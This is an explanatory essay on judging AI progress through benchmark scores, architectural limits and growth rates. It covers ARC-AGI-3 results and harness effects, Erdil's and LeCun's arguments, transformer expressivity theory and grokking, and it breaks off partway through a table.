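# Measuring AI Progress by Architecture and Rate of Change Instead of Current Performance

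## What current performance shows and what it misses

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth in what AI systems can do. People who measure or forecast it use three kinds of evidence. The most familiar is current performance, meaning how a system scores on tasks when someone tests it now. Some researchers reason instead from a system's architecture, meaning how its parts compute, store information and learn. For example, an engineer can tell from a program's design, without running a test, that it keeps no record of past conversations and so cannot recall yesterday's. Others look at the rate of change, meaning how fast abilities or the resources behind them are growing.

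A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems from different makers or different years. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the totals run to figures like 10²⁴. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If it starts at Q₀ and has doubling time T, then after time t it stands at

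Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and 1,024-fold in five years. Its current value alone doesn't show this growth, and two quantities that are equal now can differ a thousandfold in five years.

### What a good test looks like

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful benchmark to examine because its scores changed so much in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning, released it on 25 March 2026 (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*). It consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and isn't told the rules or the goal. They must learn the rules by acting and watching what happens.

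The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each level by efficiency:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the number a fairly typical human player needed on a first attempt. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The foundation ends official runs at five times the human count to save money. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15.

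Tests of this kind are direct, since nobody needs a theory of intelligence to count moves. Outsiders can also check much of the work, because the foundation publishes step-by-step human replays for the 25 public games. It keeps the other 110 private so that developers cannot train on them. It also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

A result can also overturn what the test's own builders believed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, they expected AI to remain less efficient than people, needing far more exploratory actions even when it solved a game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running with memory features OpenAI had designed for it, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and concedes that the expectation now holds only for brute-force methods. An argument from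 first principles probably would not have settled the matter as quickly.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people from a panel of about ten solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. On the public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

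### Near zero, a score carries little information

At release, the best official score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring rule makes this number ambiguous. A system that finished only the opening level of every five-level game, using three times the human's actions, would score 1/9 × 1/15, or about 0.7%. A score below 1% could therefore come from a system that learns nothing or from one that clumsily learns the first rules of every game. A level that would have taken the system six times the human's actions also counts the same as one it would never have solved.

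Test designers call this a floor effect. Scores cluster near zero, so the test can neither rank systems nor register improvement. The first weeks of ARC-AGI-3 are an example. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The foundation then changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level, which lifted scores slightly. In the April revision of the paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%, although neither model had changed. The new rule cannot account for everything, because GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% under a more generous formula. At scores this low, differences between models are about as large as the noise.

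Scores then rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in 162 days. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on 3 September. The overall increase is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 23 days. That rate cannot continue, because a score of 62.7% cannot double again. The scoring formula also inflates the growth because it squares efficiency. A system that goes from using four times as many actions as a human to twice as many doubles its efficiency but quadruples its score on that level.

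### The same model can score 63% or nearly 100%

Testers connect a model to a benchmark through a harness, the software that controls what the model sees at each step, what it can remember and which tools it can use. The choice of harness made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between turns and summarised old material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.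 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

The company stands to gain from a higher score, but François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or include information about its format. He allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and costs.

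When Astra arrived, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's maker designed. "Reasoning effort" is the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
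|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra beat its own best Standard result by 34 points. For change over time, the right comparison is between March's 0.50% and 62.7%, because both come from a minimal interface common to all providers. The 99.9% measures what a customer can get out of the model with its maker's own tools. Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW traces that mismatch in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that it had printed the comparison too.

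Scores in the right-hand column are also close to the maximum. Six settings that differ widely on the Standard harness score nearly the same in this column, and a much stronger successor could gain at most a fraction of a point. The formula caps the credit for efficiency too, so the score barely reflects that Astra at maximum effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists other scores at or near the maximum, including 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

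### A score does not identify its own cause

There are three competing explanations for models' low scores in March, and the scores don't show which is right. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University wrote around Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that perception and the interface format were not the obstacle, and that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the problem was lost memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) contends that perception, not planning, determines results on the benchmark.

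High scores have the same problem. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that training on similar puzzles explains part of its gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with targeted training but do not prove that it occurred.

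Meaningness's *How should we evaluate progress in AI* made the general complaint well before these models existed. If a paper reports that a design got a certain percentage correct but offers no hypothesis about why, the result is a "factoid" and gives no grounds for predicting the result on the next task. This seems slightly too harsh for a benchmark with private games and a human baseline, but the point about prediction is right.

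### Erdil's argument against anchoring on the present

Measures of current performance also miss tasks that no system can yet attempt. A benchmark for such a task would show only zeros, and often nobody has built one. Ege Erdil's essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) bases an argument about forecasting on this gap. He wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

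1. A forecaster can extrapolate from what AI has done and how fast that has changed. Alternatively, the forecaster can estimate how hard a task is from first principles: what the human brain uses to do it, how much training data exists, how costly feedback is.
2. People who extrapolate tend to assume that the next tasks to fall will resemble the tasks AI already does.
3. In the past this assumption missed entire classes of ability that appeared within about a decade.
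4. Most of the future economic value of AI lies in tasks that it cannot yet perform.
5. So a forecaster who only extrapolates will badly underestimate the pace, breadth and impact of progress.

For forecasts more than a few years ahead, Erdil advises against anchoring on current test scores or even on the present rate of change. He starts instead from the computing resources of the human brain.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Erdil supports with cases. One is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a well-known study of automation that estimated about 47% of US employment was at risk. Erdil quotes a passage saying that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". Deep learning, in which a network learns its behaviour from data, then made that condition obsolete.

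His next case is the phrase "prediction machines", which became popular among economists when the leading systems learned from labelled examples to classify and predict. Those economists expected AI to make predictions cheap, but the systems that arrived instead could write, draw and program. Lastly, he reproduces a table of what AI could and could not do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

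### The Acemoglu calculation

Erdil's main contemporary target is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate step by step, showing where it depends on AI's current abilities.

About 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to automation by language models. Of the tasks exposed to computer vision, only 23% would be worth automating at current cost, and Acemoglu carries that share over. The affected portion of the economy is then

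0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%

On those tasks AI saves about 30% of labour cost. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. A task that costs 85% of what it used to cost yields 1/0.85 ≈ 1.176 times as much per dollar, a gain of 17.6%. Multiplying the two gives

0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

Erdil's figure is a little above Acemoglu's. The published version of Acemoglu's paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), puts the gain at no more than 0.66%. It uses Hulten's theorem, which calculates the overall gain by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving. Using the 15% saving directly gives 0.69%, which accounts for most of the difference.

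The arithmetic is sound, and Erdil calls the result reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots). He objects to the inputs. The 20% and the 23% reflect what AI systems could do and what they cost when economists measured them, and the formula holds both figures fixed for ten years. The result is very sensitive to these inputs. Doubling the exposed share, the share worth automating and the saving would raise the gain eightfold, to about 5.5%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but none of those doublings seems implausible over a decade.

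Acemoglu, however, also expects later tasks to differ from early ones. He argues that his estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains must come from tasks that involve a lot of context and have no objective measure of success. The two men disagree about whether AI will learn to do these later tasks, and this type of calculation cannot settle that. Most of the ten years are still ahead.

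### How well the argument holds up

Erdil picked his cases after he knew how they had turned out. A fair test would collect all the forecasts people made at some date, by either method, and score them. His three cases of failed extrapolation show that the error is possible, but they are little evidence of how common it is.

Each case is also weaker than it looks. Ng's table described the systems of its day, so an ability it left out is not a failed prediction. The term "prediction machines" is partly right, because language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. The economists misjudged how much a good enough predictor could be made to do.

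Frey and Osborne deserve more credit than Erdil gives them. They describe an earlier claim that no one could write the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic, and note that Google announced self-driving cars six years later. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* quotes them as saying it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task", given enough data. Their estimate that 47% of employment was at risk of automation was not cautious either.

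A stronger criticism of them would have been that they anchored on what machines could do at the time. Their estimates were based on 70 occupations that machine-learning researchers had marked as automatable or not, by asking whether "state of the art" equipment could do the work. ENR's *Can a robot do your job* quotes their reason for judging some jobs safe: these involve tasks "at which machines are relatively poor", such as creative work, social interaction and handling objects in cluttered spaces. This reasoning failed for creative work, as image generators show, but held up longer for physical handling. Erdil himself wrote in 2025 that AI systems still performed very poorly at robotics.

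Anchoring on current performance can also make forecasts too optimistic. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, gives the example of self-driving cars. Promising results in a 2007 competition set off a race worth billions, but sixteen years and millions of driverless miles later, the cars were still not ready for general use. Each solved problem had exposed another, such as wet concrete, fire scenes, or people putting traffic cones on the bonnet. The essay concludes that timelines for human-level AI based on present abilities will tend to be too short, while Erdil concludes that they will be too long. Assuming that the unsolved part of a problem resembles the solved part can lead to errors in either direction.

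Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress once AI can perform a task at some minimal level. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 offer a small test of this. In March 2026, every model scored below 1%, so there was no trend to extrapolate. By July the record was 7.8%, and the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that anyone who extended the trend would expect the benchmark to be saturated by the end of the year. Within two months, Astra had saturated it on one harness and was well over halfway there on the other.

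This is only one benchmark, and a fast-moving one, but it exposes a gap in the concession because Erdil never says where the minimal level lies. A forecaster looking at 0.50% in March could not tell whether the models were about to climb or had not yet started.

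## Judging AI progress from architecture

A score near zero doesn't show whether a system is about to improve, but its design sometimes does. If a task needs a kind of computation that the design rules out, no amount of training will raise the score. An argument of this kind has three steps:

1. The task requires a certain kind of computation or learning.
2. The architecture can't supply it.
3. So more training of the same architecture won't produce a system that does the task.

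One of the oldest examples is a single-layer network. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold. Suppose the output should be 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Two zeros must give 0, so θ can't be negative. Either input alone must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Since θ isn't negative, their sum is also greater than θ, and the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. More training can't fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold solves the problem.

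A network with an extra layer can compute XOR. It can compute "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" separately, then output 1 when the first is true and the second is false. The proof about the smaller network is still correct, but it doesn't apply after this small change to the design.

### One pass through a transformer

Essentially all of today's large language models are built on the transformer. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe what happens in a forward pass, the computation that produces one new token:

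1. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.
2. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions. The model scores how relevant each position is to each other position, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.
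3. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately.
4. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token.

A transformer computes all positions in a layer at the same time, using only results from the layer below. This makes it efficient to train on parallel hardware. It also fixes the number of consecutive stages of computation. A model with 92 layers has 92 stages, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

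One task is to report the final order of five numbered cups in a row after a long list of swaps. A person would follow the swaps one at a time, but a fixed stack of layers can't do that once there are many more swaps than layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass through the model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming "log precision". This means that each number inside the model has a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to point to any position in the text, but too little to store the whole text in one number.

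TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve under two limits. The circuit's depth must stay fixed as the input grows, and the number of gates can grow at most polynomially. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. The proof replaces each operation in the transformer with a shallow circuit of this kind. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical use, so slightly more precise numbers would not remove the limit.

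Many ordinary problems, such as deciding whether a large set of if-then rules is consistent, appear to lie outside TC⁰. This conclusion depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question in August 2026.

Merrill and Sabharwal also state that their limit concerns exact solutions on sufficiently large inputs. In the cups problem, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, and a trillion would take 40. A few dozen layers might therefore be enough for any list that anyone would type, even if the theory implies that the network would fail on a long enough list. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the if-then problem.

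### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before answering, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If f(x) is the token that the model produces for text x, and the dot means "followed by", then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

With this method, the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. It needs only the last order and the next swap to write the next line. A thousand swaps take at least a thousand passes through the full stack, so the number of consecutive stages grows with the size of the problem.

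In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of chain-of-thought steps it takes relative to the length of its input.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
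| About n | Every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result for the second row, which is that a model using the form of attention found in real models stays within TC⁰ when it takes a logarithmic number of steps. A short chain of thought therefore adds little, at least in theory.

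The proof for longer chains shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

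Attention produces averages, which makes head positions awkward to match. A position of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing the pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) and rescaling both to the same length. The pairs are then identical, so the model can match them.

In this theory, adding steps keeps expanding the set of problems a model can solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that r^(1+ε) steps solve strictly more problems than r steps, for any ε above zero and any reasonable r that is at least the input length n. Earlier results separated n steps from n⁹, but not from n² or n^1.01.

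A model can also add stages without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews "looped" transformers, which do this by running the same layers repeatedly. With the same number of iterations, they can do every deterministic computation that chain of thought can.

All these results concern what some set of weights could compute, and they don't guarantee that training will find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. Meaningness similarly objects that, in AI generally, a proof about what happens in the limit is of little use if the computation would take a trillion years. This objection applies both to proofs that transformers can't do something and to proofs that they can.

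### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different argument against language models. It concerns autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time and condition each token on the previous ones. A Japanese page that reproduces his posts, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, gives his definition of e as the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

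success = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the model succeeds 37% of the time over 100 tokens and about 0.004% of the time over 1,000. Training can reduce e, but halving it only doubles the length at which a given success rate holds. To succeed 90% of the time over 1,000 tokens, a model can make at most about one fatal error per 9,500 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, the limit is about one per million. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

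The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real systems. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

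Assuming that errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of questions and gets a fifth of its tokens wrong on those, but makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per token, and it answers 95% of questions correctly. For answers of 100 tokens, the formula would give 37%.

Repair matters even more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance of going off track at each step, and r the chance of getting back on. After many steps, the share of answers on track settles at

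r / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, this is 95%, and it hardly depends on length. When r is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. The two calculations measure slightly different things, because a repaired answer still contains the mistake, but people usually care whether the final version of a proof or program works.

An outside checker can let a model correct its errors. Miranda's example is Lean, a programming language with software that verifies mathematical proofs. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time but can try each step up to three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail on about one step in a million, and the model completes all 1,000 steps of a 1,000-step task about 99.9% of the time. The gain is much smaller if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Many tasks also have no such checker.

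*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers another reply, based on the idea that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If k of the n tokens are key, then

success ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens does little by itself to raise the chance of success. If a 1,000-token text has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and 980 others with a 0.001% error rate, the chance of success is 81%, the same as with a uniform error rate that has the same average. Concentration helps only if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. At 10,000 tokens, the chance of success is 74% if there are still 20 key tokens, but 12% if there are 200.

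The definition of e is also a problem. A token leaves the tree only if no continuation can reach a correct answer, so a mistake that the model later corrects doesn't count. This makes e lower than the rate of visible mistakes and much harder to measure. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the argument formally for a task with a single correct response, but most questions have many acceptable answers. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant accepts that long outputs drift from the training data but denies that unfamiliar text must be incoherent or false.

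Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems better but reports no measurements. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) come closer to a test in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, where they studied long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In their account, small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. A formula with only two adjustable numbers matched the observed accuracy well on a variety of tasks, though not all. LeCun is therefore right that errors can build up with length. But Raju and Netrapalli also show that changing the prompt can reduce the error rate, which suggests that e is not a fixed property of the design.

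LeCun's alternative is an energy-based model, which assigns each whole answer a number, called its energy, that is low when the answer fits the question. The system would search for an abstract representation with low energy and then turn it into text. According to *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), judging the whole answer at once avoids committing to one token at a time, but converting energies into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, that sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. Searching for one good answer avoids the sum, but training must still give wrong answers high energy.

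### Lists of missing parts

Some critics name abilities that language models lack and infer that the design is incomplete. In the 2024 interview, LeCun lists four: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He says language models have at best primitive versions of these and "certainly can't plan".

He proposes a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, as he explained in an April 2026 account by Brown University. A system can use the model to plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he applies the same idea to designing chemical compounds and treating patients.

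LeCun thinks text is too poor a source for learning a world model. He estimates that a language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total, around 50 times as much as the language model. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objects that language is already compressed, and that enough jokes about falling cups might teach a system about gravity. LeCun answers that people rarely write down what they learned as babies.

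These figures complicate LeCun's other well-known point, about sample efficiency (how few examples a learner needs). In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he notes that most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems fail after millions of hours of simulated practice. But by his own estimate, a teenager starts with a huge amount of visual experience, and he argues that machines lack a way to gain such background knowledge by observation. The 20 hours therefore measure how quickly a person with that background picks up a new skill, and shouldn't be compared with a machine's entire training.

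Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a partly similar list in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that current systems lack continual learning, meaning they don't remember what someone has told them, and that they have weak multimodal abilities and use computers poorly. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade. Unlike LeCun, he considered them difficult but solvable and did not call for abandoning the current approach. The two therefore partly agree on what is missing but disagree about step 2 of the architectural argument.

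LeCun argues against language models' ability to reason on the grounds that they spend the same amount of computation on each token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one with an answer of the same length. But as he says himself, the total is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model that writes a long chain of thought for a hard question spends more computation on it. He calls the related method of generating many answers and selecting the best one "horribly inefficient", which is an objection to how much computation it uses.

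### Hanson on starting over

In *AI Architecture*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson observes that AI developers repeatedly start again with new architectures instead of building on old ones. He takes this as evidence that better architectures have contributed substantially to progress. He adds that the best systems of every decade looked impressive in a similar way to language models, and concludes that more hardware and data alone would not turn language models into AI with a wide range of human-level abilities. He would use the past rate of progress to forecast the missing innovations.

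Hanson's approach has an advantage over a list of missing parts because it doesn't require knowing what the next design will be. But frequent restarts could have other causes, such as changes in hardware that favour different designs. The record has also become less clear since the field settled on the transformer, introduced in 2017. Kolaitis and Sengupta still describe it as the critical component of essentially all large language models in 2026.

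Developers did change how they use it, moving from classifying text to generating text and then adding chains of thought. If those changes count as new architecture, Hanson was right that hardware and data would not be enough. If they don't, the field has gone nine years without the kind of restart he describes. His argument needs a rule for counting restarts, but he doesn't supply one. He proposes a project to track how surprising each new design is, relative to a prior probability for every possible architecture, but that prior would be very difficult to define.

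He also measures progress by the share of world income spent on AI, and finds that AI is far from dominant by that measure. One reader replies that AI could do most physical work and still account for a small share of spending if it were cheap.

### How claims of a ceiling have fared

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal cited evidence that GPT-4 couldn't solve reasoning problems based on the theoretical limits, and that it did worse as problems required more dependent steps. The theorem about what a model can compute in a single pass still holds, but it has become much less useful as a guide to what products can do, because most modern language models write intermediate steps.

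The evidence so far counts against LeCun's 2024 claim about planning. He expected systems that plan their answers to arrive within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, however, classes GPT, Claude and Gemini as transformers that generate text token by token. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra also scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games require planning. LeCun could reply that the model does not plan in his sense, by searching over predicted states of the world, and the score can't refute that. But if a system that "can't plan" in this sense can still win such games, the claim predicts much less than most listeners would assume.

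LeCun's word "doomed" is harder to assess. If it meant that models could not produce long, correct outputs, their high scores on research-level mathematics are evidence against it. But LeCun never gave a value for e, and any success so far is consistent with a small enough e. A 2025 claim that reasoning "collapses" on long tasks is also in doubt, because the accumulated noise described by Raju and Netrapalli could also explain the failures.

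Other claims have held up better. In the standard design that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, a model's weights stay fixed after training, so a model that seems to learn from a conversation is relying on its context or on stored notes. Physical skills have also remained difficult for AI, as Erdil noted of robotics.

Some evidence also supports LeCun's doubts about world models. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes experiments in which predictive models recovered the hidden state of a very simple world but diverged from it as the number of possible states grew. In the board game Othello, models predicted legal moves accurately but inferred the arrangement of the pieces poorly.

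An older example is the rule-based AI that dominated from the 1950s to the 1980s. Meaningness says that this programme collapsed around 1990, when its obstacles began to look fundamental. Adding more rules did not overcome them.

These claims are prominent rather than representative, so a failure rate calculated from them would be unreliable. One difference between them may still help in judging new claims. Those that lasted describe a particular mechanism, such as fixed weights or a single pass, while LeCun's claim about planning concerned what a whole system would be able to do, and developers could add parts to the system.

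### Telling a limit of design from a lack of training

A limit on one component restricts a whole system only if the system has no way around it. A model that can't multiply long numbers in one pass can write out the steps or call a calculator. A model with fixed weights can keep a file of notes. OpenAI's change to the ARC-AGI-3 harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score without altering the model.

Workarounds have drawbacks, though. The model must know when to use the calculator, and it must find the right note among thousands and have room to read it. A task that is impossible for the component alone may still be expensive or unreliable for the whole system. In that case, it is useful to ask how quickly these problems worsen as the task gets harder.

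When a system fails at a task, the most decisive test is whether any weights would make it succeed. If a researcher can construct such weights by hand, as Merrill and Sabharwal did for transformers that imitate Turing machines, the architecture allows a solution that training did not produce. If a researcher can prove that no such weights exist, as with the single-layer network, no amount of training will help. For most practical tasks, nobody can do either, because nobody can state exactly what computation the task requires.

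The only option is then to run experiments that vary the design as well as the amount of training. Meaningness recommends testing many variants of a program on many variants of a task. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training on easy cases and testing on harder ones. Perfect results on the harder cases would hint that a single pass is enough. Failure would be ambiguous, because the model might have learned a shortcut that works only on short inputs.

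Researchers could use the cup problem to run a better experiment. They could forbid written steps and record the longest list of swaps that a model handles reliably. They could then train one copy on ten times as many examples and build another with twice as many layers. If depth is the obstacle, the extra layers should extend the list and the extra examples should make little difference. If training is the obstacle, the extra examples should extend the list without any new layers.

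## Progress inside a network before its scores rise

Even when a system needs only more training, its test score may be a poor guide to how much. A network can develop a correct method over thousands of training steps without its test score improving. Researchers have observed this in networks small enough to reverse-engineer.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of examples generated by a fixed rule. A network could memorise its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then, long afterwards, reach perfect accuracy on the new ones too. They called this delayed improvement "grokking".

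### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing before its test accuracy rose. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then climbed to nearly 100%.

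The finished network turned addition into rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for sines.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

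One circle can't separate the answers well. At frequency 14, the answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the one that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Its errors grew much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and shrank when they kept only those five.

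They then built two measures from the same deletions. Both use the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the five key frequencies in the output. It falls once the rotation method starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five and looks only at the training pairs. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so losing five hardly affects them, but the rotation method can't work without them. A rise therefore means that the network has begun to use rotation even for pairs it had memorised.

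Computed on saved copies of the network from throughout training, these measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
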